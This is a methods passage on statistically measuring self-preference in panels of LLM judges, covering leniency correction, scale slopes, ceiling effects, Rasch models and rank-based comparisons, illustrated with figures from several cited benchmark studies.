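Counting unknowns also shows that the panel needs at least three models. A panel of n models gives n² mean scores. The additive model has one overall mean, n − 1 free leniency effects, n − 1 free quality effects and n premiums, which makes 3n − 1 unknowns. Two models give four scores for five unknowns, three give nine for eight, and four give sixteen for eleven.

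Scores from two models are enough to calculate the sum of their own-work premiums. Adding the two diagonal scores, which the models give their own work, and subtracting the other two cancels the leniency and quality effects. Panickssery and colleagues use the same logic when they argue from two self-preferences that add up to more than 100%, and neither method shows which model favours itself.

The third model doesn't have to both write and judge answers. If it only writes, the two judges' scores for its answers show which judge is more lenient. If it only judges, its scores for the other two models' answers provide a standard to compare those models' own scores against. But an estimate that depends on one extra model is only as reliable as that model, and if it favours one of the others, that bias will look like an own-work premium or hide one.

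### The steps applied to a real table

Applied to the MT-Bench scores of Zhu and colleagues, the four steps give these results:

| Judge | Own-versus-peers gap | Leniency | Own-work premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.41 | +1.05 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.06 | −0.86 | +0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.45 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.11 | −0.58 | +1.69 |

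Gemini has the largest raw gap, but about three quarters of it is leniency. Llama's gap of more than a point shrinks to 0.23 once leniency is removed. GPT-5.2 and Claude both gave their own work higher scores than expected from their strictness elsewhere, although they appeared to treat it fairly or even a little harshly.

Qwen's figure needs more caution than the other four. A premium of 1.69 implies that, without favouring its own work, Qwen would have scored its own answers 6.33, but the lowest mean in its nearly flat row is 7.87. The additive model assumes that all judges spread their scores equally widely. Qwen's scores are spread more narrowly, so most or all of the 1.69 may come from that difference.

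Leniency and the gap have to come from the same benchmark in the same study. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so subtracting its MT-Bench leniency from its MindEval gap would correct in the wrong direction. On MindEval, Claude scored every other model below the panel mean and only itself above it, by 0.41 points. Its premium is probably larger than 0.41, because step 4 would add back its strictness.

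### Two common errors

Both errors below come from including self-scores in the baseline. One makes the premiums too small, and the other makes them too large.

| Judge | Premium built in | Diagonal left in the row and column means | Self-scores left in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| D | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

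The error in the third column comes from a textbook calculation for two-way tables. It takes each cell, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. This is correct when every cell follows the same rule, but here the diagonal cells contain something extra. A premium of pᵢ raises the judge's row mean by pᵢ/n and its column mean by pᵢ/n, so subtracting both means removes part of the premium itself. The mean of the whole table is also too high, by one nth of the average premium, and adding it back gives every judge a small false bonus. The expected result on the diagonal is

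premium × (n − 2)/n + mean premium/n

In a panel of four, this calculation halves every premium and then adds 0.09. C's premium falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and the two fair judges seem to favour themselves slightly. The calculation also distorts the other entries in the table because it forces every row to sum to zero. A judge with a positive diagonal entry therefore appears to mark its rivals down, even if it treats them fairly.

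*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes figures of this kind. Models answered questions about images, and eleven open models graded all the answers, including their own, as right or wrong. The share of answers a judge accepted ranged from 40% to 72%, about as wide a spread as the models' own success rates, which ran from 33% to 63%. After subtracting the ordinary row and column means, Teja and colleagues found that all eleven models favoured their own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did so by 12.9 points, and Ministral-3-8B by only 0.5.

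Such figures can be corrected without the original table. If d is a judge's diagonal result and m is the mean of all the diagonal results, the corrected premium is (d − m/(n − 1)) × n/(n − 2). For Qwen2.5-VL-3B that gives (12.9 − 0.26) × 11/9, or about 15.4 points. Ministral's 0.5 falls to about 0.3, and the average rises from 2.6 to about 2.9. All eleven models still favour themselves, and the distortion is modest in a panel this large. In a panel of three, the uncorrected calculation would remove two thirds of each premium, then add a third of the average premium.

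The last column of the table shows what happens when step 1 includes authors' scores for their own answers. Judge A's score for B's answers should be compared with the scores from C and D, which average 6.5. Including B's own score of 7.6 raises that average to 6.87. Because B and C both inflate their scores for their own answers, A's leniency falls from 1.33 to 1.17. A's gap is still 1.33, so the remaining 0.17 appears as a premium, even though A is equally lenient towards its own work and everyone else's. The error equals the other judges' mean premium divided by n − 1, which for A is 0.5 / 3, or 0.17.

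When a member of the panel wrote the answer, the other judges' mean score can include that member's score for its own work, which is easy to overlook. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) fits a regression for each judge with this mean as the predictor, plus an extra term for the judge's own answers. If the slope were fixed at 1 and the regression had no other terms, the intercept would be the judge's leniency and the extra term its own-work premium. Any premium that the other judges give their own answers raises the mean and so distorts these estimates.

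The error in *K-Bench* is small, but it accounts for nearly half of the +0.11 that Brueckner and colleagues report for Grok 4.5. The last term in their formula is the mean of the scores that the peer judges gave the other models. For Grok, that mean covers sixteen scores, from two judges on eight models, and one of them is Sol's score for its own work. Sol's premium of about 0.8 therefore adds about 0.05 to Grok's figure. Sol's own figure hardly changes, because Grok has almost no premium.

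A study with more authors than judges can avoid the problem by measuring leniency only on models that did no judging. *K-Bench* has seven such models. With leniency measured on these seven, Sol has a leniency of −1.00 and a premium of 0.80, and Grok has a premium of 0.05.

### The average needs no correction

Either raw gap, averaged over the whole panel, equals the mean premium, as the example showed. In a complete table, it is even quicker to calculate the mean premium by subtracting the mean of all the other cells from the mean of the diagonal. In the example, that is 6.375 minus 6.0, or 0.375.

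In any complete square table, the average own-versus-peers gap equals the average own-versus-rivals gap, whether or not the additive model holds. A judge's own-versus-peers gap is sᵢᵢ − cᵢ, so the average gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the cᵢ. Every off-diagonal cell belongs to exactly one column, and every column has n − 1 of them, so the mean of the cᵢ is g. The same argument with rows shows that the average own-versus-rivals gap is also the mean of the diagonal minus g. If the additive model holds, the mean of the diagonal is μ plus the mean premium, and g is μ, because the leniency effects and the quality effects each sum to zero. Both average gaps then equal the mean premium.

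This makes some published figures useful even without the full score table. Ansari and colleagues report raw own-versus-peers gaps for their eight medical judges, from −0.75 for GPT-5.6 Terra to +0.67 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Removing leniency from each gap would require each judge's scores for the other models' answers. But leniency cancels out in the average of the eight gaps, which is about +0.17 on the scale from 0 to 5. In the simulated consultations, the average was about 0.11 for two-turn conversations and 0.17 for eight-turn ones. Individual gaps changed much more between the two lengths, and in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from +0.71 to +0.25, while Claude Opus 5's rose from −0.53 to −0.14. Without the full table, nobody can tell how much of either change came from leniency.

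Awuni and colleagues found the same contrast in pairwise choices between four model families. Their overall score for family preference, the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells, is 6.7 percentage points whether one compares along rows or down columns. The scores for single families depend heavily on the comparison. When each judge's score for its own family was compared with its scores for the others, along the rows, Qwen's judge appeared to favour its family by 16.0 points and Yi's judge to disfavour its family by 0.4. These row scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same family's answers instead, Qwen and Yi both scored 7.6 points.

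Averaging the own-versus-peers gaps does not give the average premium if some judges are not authors. In *K-Bench*, the gaps of Sol and Grok average about +0.13, while their premiums average about +0.43. The third judge, Qwen3.8-max, wrote nothing, so it has no gap. It is also the most lenient of the three, so the other two judges' leniency effects don't sum to zero.

The average premium can be small even when individual judges have large ones, because positive and negative premiums cancel out. Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference on average across their ten judges. But when they let the effect differ from judge to judge, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion. With that much spread, individual judges could favour or disfavour their own work by half a point or more.

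### Which quantities the table can determine

If all four judges in the example scored their own work another half point higher, only the diagonal scores would change. Each own-versus-peers gap would rise by 0.5 and the leniencies would stay the same, so the premiums calculated in step 4 would each rise by 0.5. We can therefore detect a premium from the table even when every judge shares it.

Leniency that all the judges share, by contrast, cancels out of every difference in the four steps. It raises only the overall mean, where it can't be told apart from better answers.

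The three judges in *K-Bench* ranked the nine models in almost the same order but disagreed about how high to score them. The rubric defines a score of 8 as work that a scientist would accept after minor edits. Qwen3.8-max and Grok 4.5 each scored two models above 8, while Sol scored none above it. The four steps show that Sol is about a point stricter than the other two, but they can't show whether Sol is too strict or the other two are too lenient. A panel of three judges like Sol would have agreed that no model was good enough.

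The premium can reflect a bonus for a judge's own work or a penalty on its rivals' work. Judge B in the example may have average leniency and add 0.6 points to its own work. Or its usual standard may be 0.6 points more lenient than average, and it may take 0.6 points off every rival's work. Both accounts predict the same four scores, so the premium measures only how a judge treats its own work relative to its rivals' work.

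When a judge marks down a single rival, one of the differences in step 1 stands out. Sol scored Claude Opus 5, its closest competitor, 1.82 points below the other judges' mean, the largest shortfall among the models it judged. Leaving Opus out of the seven models that did no judging lowers Sol's premium from 0.80 to 0.66. Sol still favours its own work by this measure, but part of the original premium comes from its low score for Opus.

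## When judges use the scoring scale differently

Subtracting a judge's leniency as a single number is correct only if the judge overscores good and bad answers by the same amount. A judge that scores almost everything between 7 and 8 scores bad answers too high and good ones too low. Its measured leniency therefore depends on which answers it graded, and its own answers may be much better or worse than those.

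A judge's **scale slope** is how far its scores move when quality rises by one unit. The additive model gives every judge a slope of 1. The slope is below 1 for a judge that bunches its scores and above 1 for one that exaggerates differences.

### How a low slope creates a false premium

Suppose that judge i has slope b and no own-work premium, while all the other judges have slope 1. Its score for author j is μ + aᵢ + b × qⱼ, which differs by (b − 1) × qⱼ from what the additive model expects. On its own work the difference is (b − 1) × qᵢ, and this goes into the own-versus-peers gap. Its rivals' quality effects average −qᵢ/(n − 1), so on their work the difference averages −(b − 1) × qᵢ/(n − 1), which step 2 counts as leniency. Subtracting the second from the first in step 4 leaves:

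*false premium of i* = (b − 1) × qᵢ × n/(n − 1)

In a panel of four, a judge with a slope of 0.5 gets a false premium of −0.67 if its quality effect is +1, and +0.67 if it is −1. Bunched scores therefore make a judge that writes well appear to underrate its own work, and one that writes badly appear to favour it. A judge whose writing is average gets no false premium, whatever its slope.

Judge D in the four-model example writes the worst answers and scores them fairly. If its slope were halved, it would give A's, B's and C's answers 5.75, 6.0 and 5.25, and its own 5.0. The four steps would then give D a leniency of −0.83, an own-versus-peers gap of −0.17 and a false premium of 0.67. If B had the low slope instead, its real premium of 0.6 would come out as −0.07, because B writes the best answers.

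A low slope also distorts the other judges' premiums, since each judge is part of the baseline for the rest. When D has half the slope, B's premium rises by 0.17 and C's falls by 0.21. Even the mean premium, which needed no correction for leniency, rises from 0.375 to 0.54. Different slopes shift the mean premium by the covariance between slope and quality, which is the sum of bᵢ × qᵢ divided by n − 1. If the models that write the best work also separate good work from bad most sharply, the panel's average self-preference will look too large. This overlap is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that models with higher task accuracy were also more accurate judges.

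### Scores near the top of the scale

A lenient judge may have no room left to favour itself, because the scoring scale has a highest mark. Suppose two judges each try to add one point to their own answers on a scale that stops at 10. Without the extra point, the strict judge would have given its four answers 6, 6, 7 and 7, so it gives them 7, 7, 8 and 8. The lenient judge would have given its answers 9, 9, 10 and 10, and can only raise them all to 10. Trying to add one point therefore raises the strict judge's mean by a full point and the lenient judge's by half a point.

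A ceiling can also produce a negative premium where no bias exists. Suppose a judge gives its rivals' mediocre answers 8 while the panel gives them 6, so the judge's leniency is 2. If the panel gives the judge's own excellent answers 9.5, the same leniency would raise them to 11.5. The judge can give at most 10, so its gap on its own answers is at most 0.5 and its calculated premium is at most −1.5. A floor causes the opposite error, a positive premium without bias, when a strict judge's own answers are so poor that it can't mark them down by its usual amount.

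In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench table, Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers a mean of 9.88 out of 10. If the scores were whole numbers, at least 88% of them must have been 10s. Its premium of +0.36 from the four steps is hard to interpret, because the model had almost no room to score itself higher.

### How to check for uneven scales

The simplest check is to plot each judge's scores against the other judges' scores for the same work, leaving out all self-scores as in steps 1 and 2. If the judges use the scale alike, their points lie along parallel lines, and each line's height reflects the judge's leniency. A shallower line is a sign of a low slope, and a line that flattens towards the right is a sign of a ceiling.

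A study should also report the spread of each judge's scores and the share at the highest mark. In the MT-Bench table, Qwen's mean scores for the other four models span only 0.15 points, while the average scores from the remaining judges span 1.42. Before modelling the ratings that 17 open-weight judges gave to 1,600 news summaries, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, confirmed that the judges, taken together, used all five marks on the scale. This check is useful, but an individual judge could still have used only two of them.

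Because of regression to the mean, random error in the baseline can make a judge's slope look lower than it is. If the other judges score an answer unusually high by chance, the judge under examination will tend to score it lower than they did, even if it uses the scale exactly as they do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran into this problem when comparing 12 LLM judges with human markers on 977 Brazilian exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But the same human marks had been used to sort the essays into weak and strong, so regression to the mean would have produced some of that pattern anyway.

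Sunkavalli therefore turned to four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently, using one person's marks to sort the essays by quality and the other's as the standard for the judges. All 11 judges in this test still compressed the scale on two of the sets. There was no compression on the third set, and on the fourth the typical judge spread its scores out more than the human marker did. So a slope measured on one task may be wrong for another. A panel can run the same check on each judge by using half of the remaining judges to sort the answers and the other half as the baseline.

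The judges' instructions can prevent some of the bunching. *Agents-as-Peers* prompted its judges to use the full range, to avoid clustering at 7 and 8, and to give at least three distinct scores when three or more answers differed in quality. Such instructions may reduce the differences between judges, but the spread of scores still needs checking afterwards.

### Standardising each judge's scores

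Standardising means subtracting a judge's mean score from each of its scores and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores, so a score of +1 is one standard deviation above the judge's mean. Applying the four steps to the standardised scores gives the premium in standard deviations. Ansari and colleagues mainly use ranks to measure self-preference, but they repeated their comparison on standardised scores as a check.

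The mean and standard deviation should come only from the judge's scores for other models' work, because otherwise the premium affects the scale used to measure it. Suppose a judge gives three rivals 6, 7 and 8, and itself 9. The rivals' scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so the judge's own score is 2 standard deviations above the mean. Including the 9 raises the mean to 7.5 and the standard deviation to 1.29, so the judge's own score is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With four scores in the calculation, that figure could never exceed 1.5, however much the judge favoured itself.

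Leaving out the judge's own work distorts standardised scores in a small panel, because each judge's spread is then calculated from a different set of authors. B and D, the best and worst authors in the four-model example, each grade rivals that include only one of the two extremes. Their scores are less spread out than A's and C's even though all the slopes are equal, so standardising stretches them too much. This would give the fair judge D a false premium of −0.35 standard deviations. In a panel of twelve, leaving out one author usually matters much less.

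The method also assumes that differences in spread come from how judges use the scale. A judge that gave marks at random between 1 and 10 would have a large spread and a slope of zero, and standardising would treat its marks as if they reflected large differences in quality. Averaging over many questions before measuring the spread removes much of this noise. Dividing by a spread close to zero also turns tiny differences into large ones, so the method would be poorly suited to the two judges that barely used the scale in the study by Chae and colleagues.

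*Agents-as-Peers* standardised each judge's scores to test its ranking of twelve models. The top five kept their order and no model moved more than two places (a rank correlation of 0.979 with the raw ranking). As with the study's adjustment for severity, a stable ranking is weak evidence about the premiums, because each premium depends on how one judge uses the scale.

### A separate slope for each judge

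Instead of rescaling the scores beforehand, a model can estimate the slopes along with everything else:

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢ × qⱼ + eᵢⱼ, when i and j are different models

The premium is then the judge's score for its own work minus the score that its own line predicts for work of that quality. The slopes need a fixed unit, because doubling all of them and halving all the quality effects would leave every prediction unchanged. The usual choice is to make them average 1. Fitting this model by least squares to the off-diagonal means in the table of Zhu and colleagues gives:

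| Judge | Slope | Premium with equal slopes | Premium with separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.65 | +0.36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.26 | +0.80 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.61 | +0.33 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.13 | +1.69 | +0.26 |

Qwen no longer stands out. Its scores barely respond to quality, so its line predicts 7.76 for its own weak answers, only 0.26 below the 8.02 it gave them. GPT-5.2 now has the largest premium, though its estimate has hardly changed. The mean premium falls from 0.68 to 0.21 because the two judges with low slopes also write the weakest answers, and that combination inflated the earlier mean.

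A straight line can't account for the scale's ceiling. It predicts a score of 9.99 out of 10 for Gemini's own answers, so Gemini's new estimate could hardly have been positive. The estimate of −0.11 is therefore no evidence that Gemini is fair to itself or hard on itself.

Fitting separate slopes also makes the estimates less certain, because the model has 13 free quantities to estimate from the 20 off-diagonal means, compared with nine when the slopes are equal. A panel of three would have only six such means for seven unknowns, so separate slopes require a panel of at least four. Each judge's premium is in points on its own scale, and dividing by the judge's slope converts it to the panel's average scale. GPT-5.2's premium of 0.72 becomes 0.57, while Qwen's 0.26 would become about 2 points, mostly because its slope is so close to zero.

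### Ordered-category models

All the methods so far treat the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. An ordered-category model drops this assumption. It assumes instead that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into the marks a judge can give, and the model estimates them from the data, so some marks can cover a wider range of quality than others. The model allows for a ceiling because the highest mark has no upper limit on the hidden scale.

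*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, demonstrated such a model on simulated scores from 1 to 10. The gaps between neighbouring cutpoints ranged from 0.62 units at the top of the scale to 1.82 in its upper middle, so one extra mark stood for almost three times as much quality in the upper middle as at the top. A premium of "half a point" would therefore represent different amounts of quality depending on where it fell on the scale.

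Their model adds an effect for each grader, an effect for each model that wrote answers, and a term for each combination of the two. In one simulation, two LLM judges and a person graded answers from two models, each related to one of the judges. The combination terms suggested that each judge favoured its relative, although the intervals overlapped too much to be sure. With six combinations and ten quantities to estimate, the data alone could not determine all the terms, and the model also relied on prior assumptions that kept each effect fairly close to zero. The additive model allows a special term only on the diagonal, which avoids much of that dependence in a larger panel.

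The results are in units of the hidden scale, which mean little to most readers, so Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating scores from the fitted model to see how large an effect is in ordinary marks. Their example uses the same cutpoints for every grader. The model handles uneven steps and ceilings, but a judge with a low slope can still get a false premium unless the model gives that judge its own slope or cutpoints.

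### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational researchers have long used a close relative of these models to separate the severity of examiners from the quality of exam scripts. The many-facet Rasch model predicts the odds of a judge giving one mark rather than the mark just below it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out the version with separate terms for the work, the rater, the question asked about the work and the response category. In the notation of a cross-judging study, with an own-work term added, it becomes:

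log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θⱼ − αᵢ − δₘ − τₖ + πᵢ (the last term only when i = j)

- P(k) is the probability that judge i gives author j's work mark k on criterion m, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next mark down.
- θⱼ is the quality of the work. In a fuller version, every answer has its own θ.
- αᵢ is the severity of the judge, so a lenient judge has a low value.
- δₘ is the difficulty of the criterion. High marks for completeness may be harder to get than high marks for clarity, for example.
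- τₖ is the threshold for moving from mark k − 1 to mark k.
- πᵢ is the own-work premium.

All the terms are in logits, the units of log-odds, so adding 1 to the right-hand side multiplies the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7. As in the additive model, severities and qualities need a fixed zero point.

Log-odds have no ceiling but marks do, so the same premium can raise marks by different amounts. On a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a premium of 1 logit raises an expected mark of 3.0 to 3.5, but raises one of 4.71 only to 4.88. The model can recover the same premium from either rise. But if a judge gives its own answers only the highest mark, the model can't determine the size of the premium, because any sufficiently large one is consistent with the data.

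One of Sachdeva and Boudol's bias terms has the same role as πᵢ, although they did not study judges' own work. They had nine LLMs rate thousands of social-media comments for hatefulness, and analysed the ratings using quality and difficulty values already fixed from human ratings. For each combination of a model and a targeted identity group, they added a term measuring how far the model's severity towards comments about that group differed from its general severity. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, and all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted. The same term would measure an own-work premium if it were applied to a judge's own answers instead of comments about a group.

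The thresholds can also reveal problems with the scale. Each should be higher than the last, because it should take more hatefulness to move from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to reach "agree". The LLMs' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the five responses did not work as five steps. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence question (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect), so agreement alone did not reveal the problem. Merging responses can repair such a scale, though some detail is lost.

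The standard Rasch model does not solve the slope problem, because it assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to quality. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that this assumption is deliberate. In the Rasch tradition, researchers treat badly fitting data as information about the raters or the questions and do not adjust the model to accommodate them. A judge that bunches its scores should therefore show up in the fit statistics, but its estimated premium stays wrong until the model gives that judge its own thresholds or slope.

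### What a Rasch analysis of LLM judges found

Sunkavalli's study is one of the largest applications of the Rasch model to LLM judges. Each of the 12 judges scored all 977 Brazilian essays three times on five criteria. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, at 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, at 189 below, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The two were 2.72 logits apart in the Rasch model, which means that for the same essay and criterion, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 15 times Claude's. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so correlation alone would not have revealed this difference in severity.

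Students wrote the essays, so none of this spread can come from judges favouring their own work. If judges like these scored their own and each other's work, the raw gap between a judge's score for its own work and its peers' scores for the same work would mostly reflect differences in severity.

The Rasch model fit poorly. Its fit statistics ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, where 1 is the expected value, because the five scores that a judge gave in one reply moved together more than the model predicts. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Rasch results as descriptive and checks every conclusion about severity against the raw means, which rank the judges in the same order. When every judge scores every answer, simple averages may be enough to compare severity, unless ceiling effects or uneven scale steps distort the averages.

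The case for the model is stronger when scores are missing. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 AI companions using three judges from different developers. Dropping the judge from a companion's own family would avoid favouritism, but it would give a companion that lost a strict judge an advantage over one that lost a lenient judge. The paper uses a Rasch-type model to put the scores back on one scale, and reports the range of the judges' severities to show how much correction the scores needed.

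A more flexible correction can do worse than a simple one. Sunkavalli also tried three ways of adjusting each judge's scores to match the human marks, using 100 essays to set the correction and 400 others to test it. Without any correction, the typical error was 191 points. Subtracting a constant, which is equivalent to removing leniency, reduced it to 160. Matching the spread as well reduced it to 154, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The third method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse than either, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the 100 essays. A judge's disagreements about particular essays remained after all three corrections and accounted for almost as much of the variation in scores as severity did.

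## When judges rank or choose instead of scoring

General leniency can raise all of a judge's scores, but it doesn't affect strict rankings or choices between two answers, because the judge can favour one answer only by placing another lower. A strict ranking of eight answers uses each place from first to eighth once, so every judge's ranks add up to 36 and average 4.5. A choice between two answers always has one winner and one loser.

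In the additive model, leniency cancels when judge i compares the work of authors j and k, because both scores contain μ + aᵢ and the difference between them is qⱼ − qₖ plus noise. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British exam boards have used this property for decades. In an older method, examiners decided whether a script was above, at or below a grade boundary, which worked only if they all had the same standard in mind. From the late 1990s, studies asked them which of two scripts was better, so their severity cancelled out. Favouritism does not cancel, so most studies did not let examiners judge scripts from their own board. Bramley notes that researchers could instead have measured this "home board bias" from the data.

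Ranking also removes differences in how judges use the scale. A judge that scores every answer between 7 and 8 can produce the same ranking as one that uses the whole scale. A strict ranking also makes a judge separate two answers when it would have given both a 10. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that judges disagreed far less about which systems were better when they chose between answers than when they scored them from 0 to 5, though the final pairwise analysis included only 11 systems.

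### Author quality still distorts the row comparison

A model that writes the best answers will rank them first even without favouritism, so the own-versus-rivals gap is still misleading. Awuni and colleagues calculated the size of this error for pairwise choices. Models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. Four judges compared each pair in both presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a model family.

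A family's support is the share of its comparisons that it wins under a given judge, with half a win to each side if the judge picks different winners in the two orders. Each judge's four support figures add up to 2 and average 0.5, so the leniency term is zero and the model becomes:

*support from judge i for family j* = 0.5 + qⱼ + γᵢⱼ

The interaction γᵢⱼ is the extra support that judge i gives family j, beyond what that family gets from the panel as a whole. The quality effects sum to zero, and so do the interactions along every row and down every column. Along judge i's row, the three rivals' quality effects therefore sum to −qᵢ and their interactions to −γᵢᵢ. Subtracting the rivals' average support from the support for the judge's own family gives:

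*row-wise contrast* = (qᵢ + γᵢᵢ) + (qᵢ + γᵢᵢ)/3 = 4/3 × (qᵢ + γᵢᵢ)

Down the column, every judge assesses the same family, so qᵢ cancels. The other three judges' interactions with that family sum to −γᵢᵢ, which leaves:

*column-wise contrast* = γᵢᵢ + γᵢᵢ/3 = 4/3 × γᵢᵢ

These are the results, with small differences due to rounding:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Mean support from the other judges | Row-wise contrast | Part due to quality | Column-wise contrast |
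|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.084 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.058 | −0.026 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.057 | +0.023 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | −0.080 | +0.076 |

All four families do better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The row-wise contrast tracks ability closely because part of it reflects quality. That part accounts for more than half of Qwen's 16-point contrast and hides a preference in Yi that is as large as Qwen's.

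In a fixed-total design, the row-wise contrast also contains no information beyond the diagonal cell. Qwen's judge gave its own family 0.620, so its average for the other three had to be 0.460. Saying "this judge picks its own family's answers 62% of the time" therefore expresses the row-wise contrast in different units and has the same flaw.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) made the column comparison in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* and found no self-preference. Four models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges chose between summaries of about equal length. Only GPT-OSS-120b both wrote summaries and judged them. In one version of the test, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other judges chose. The difference was at most 1.5 points in all four versions. But judges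 differed by up to 15 points on other models' summaries, so a preference of a few points in this one judge could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Scores and ranks that point in opposite directions

Ansari and colleagues had their eight medical judges both score and rank the same answers. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the mean rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank that its own author gave it. A positive figure means that the author placed its answer closer to first than its peers did. The pooled figure of +1.22 places has a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The two columns of mean ranks below come from the published win rates and rank biases:

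| Judge | Mean rank for its own answers | Other judges' mean rank for them | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
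| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra is probably a severe judge, which would explain the conflict, because severity lowers scores but not ranks. The published averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.67 and that the other judges gave them about 4.42. Terra's own-work premium in points would be positive if it gave rivals a mean score below about 3.3.

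Across the eight judges, the score gaps and the rank biases have a correlation of about −0.25, so using the raw score gaps to find the most self-favouring judges would have worked no better than chance. Leniency cancels in the average of the eight score gaps, which is +0.17 points. Like the ranks, this average indicates that the panel as a whole favours its own work.

Ansari and colleagues also checked whether the scoring criteria had caused the effect, which could happen if some models write in the style the criteria reward. For 100 randomly chosen questions, the judges ranked the answers on overall quality without criteria. The rank bias was +1.26 places, almost the same as before, although the interval for Qwen 3.8 27B now included zero. The judges' rankings with and without criteria agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time.

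In another check, on 200 questions, the judges were told which model had written each answer. Their self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style, format or the evidence it uses.

In the simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 places), but it was positive for all eight judges at all four conversation lengths. In standardised scores, the panel also favoured its own conversations, by 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations.

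Ansari and colleagues published before the blinded physician review was complete, so nobody can yet say which judges were right about the answers. The two GPT judges might see strengths in their own answers that doctors would also value but the other judges missed. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked it only once under each condition.

### How one judge's favouritism pushes its rivals down

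A judge that moves its own answer up three places has to move three rivals down one place each. The baseline for an answer is the mean rank the other judges give it, and their self-preference pushes that rank down. The measured rank bias is therefore larger than the distance a judge actually lifts its own answer.

Suppose that each of n judges lifts its own answer by p places. Each judge then pushes its rivals down by p places in total, an average of p/(n − 1) each. An author's own judge ranks it p places too high, and the other judges rank it p/(n − 1) places too low on average, so:

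*measured rank bias* = p + p/(n − 1) = p × n/(n − 1)

With eight judges, the measured bias is 8/7 times the lift, so a measured bias of 1.22 corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places. Awuni and colleagues' column-wise contrasts are similarly 4/3 times the lift, so their average of 6.7 percentage points corresponds to a lift of about 5 points.

The win rates in the medical study lead to the same result. If no judge favoured its own work, the ranks that the eight models gave themselves would average 4.5, because the quality effects cancel. On average, the models placed their own answers above 65.2% of rivals' answers, which corresponds to a mean rank of 3.43, or 1.07 places better than 4.5.

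For a single judge, the correction depends on which answers are displaced. If displacement were spread evenly, Sol's lift would fall from 2.94 places to 2.82, and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 0.32 to 0.15. But a judge that lifts its own answer from fifth to second pushes down only the answers that were second, third and fourth. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers were usually near the bottom, where few answers could be lifted past them, so displacement probably explains less than 0.17 of its 0.32.

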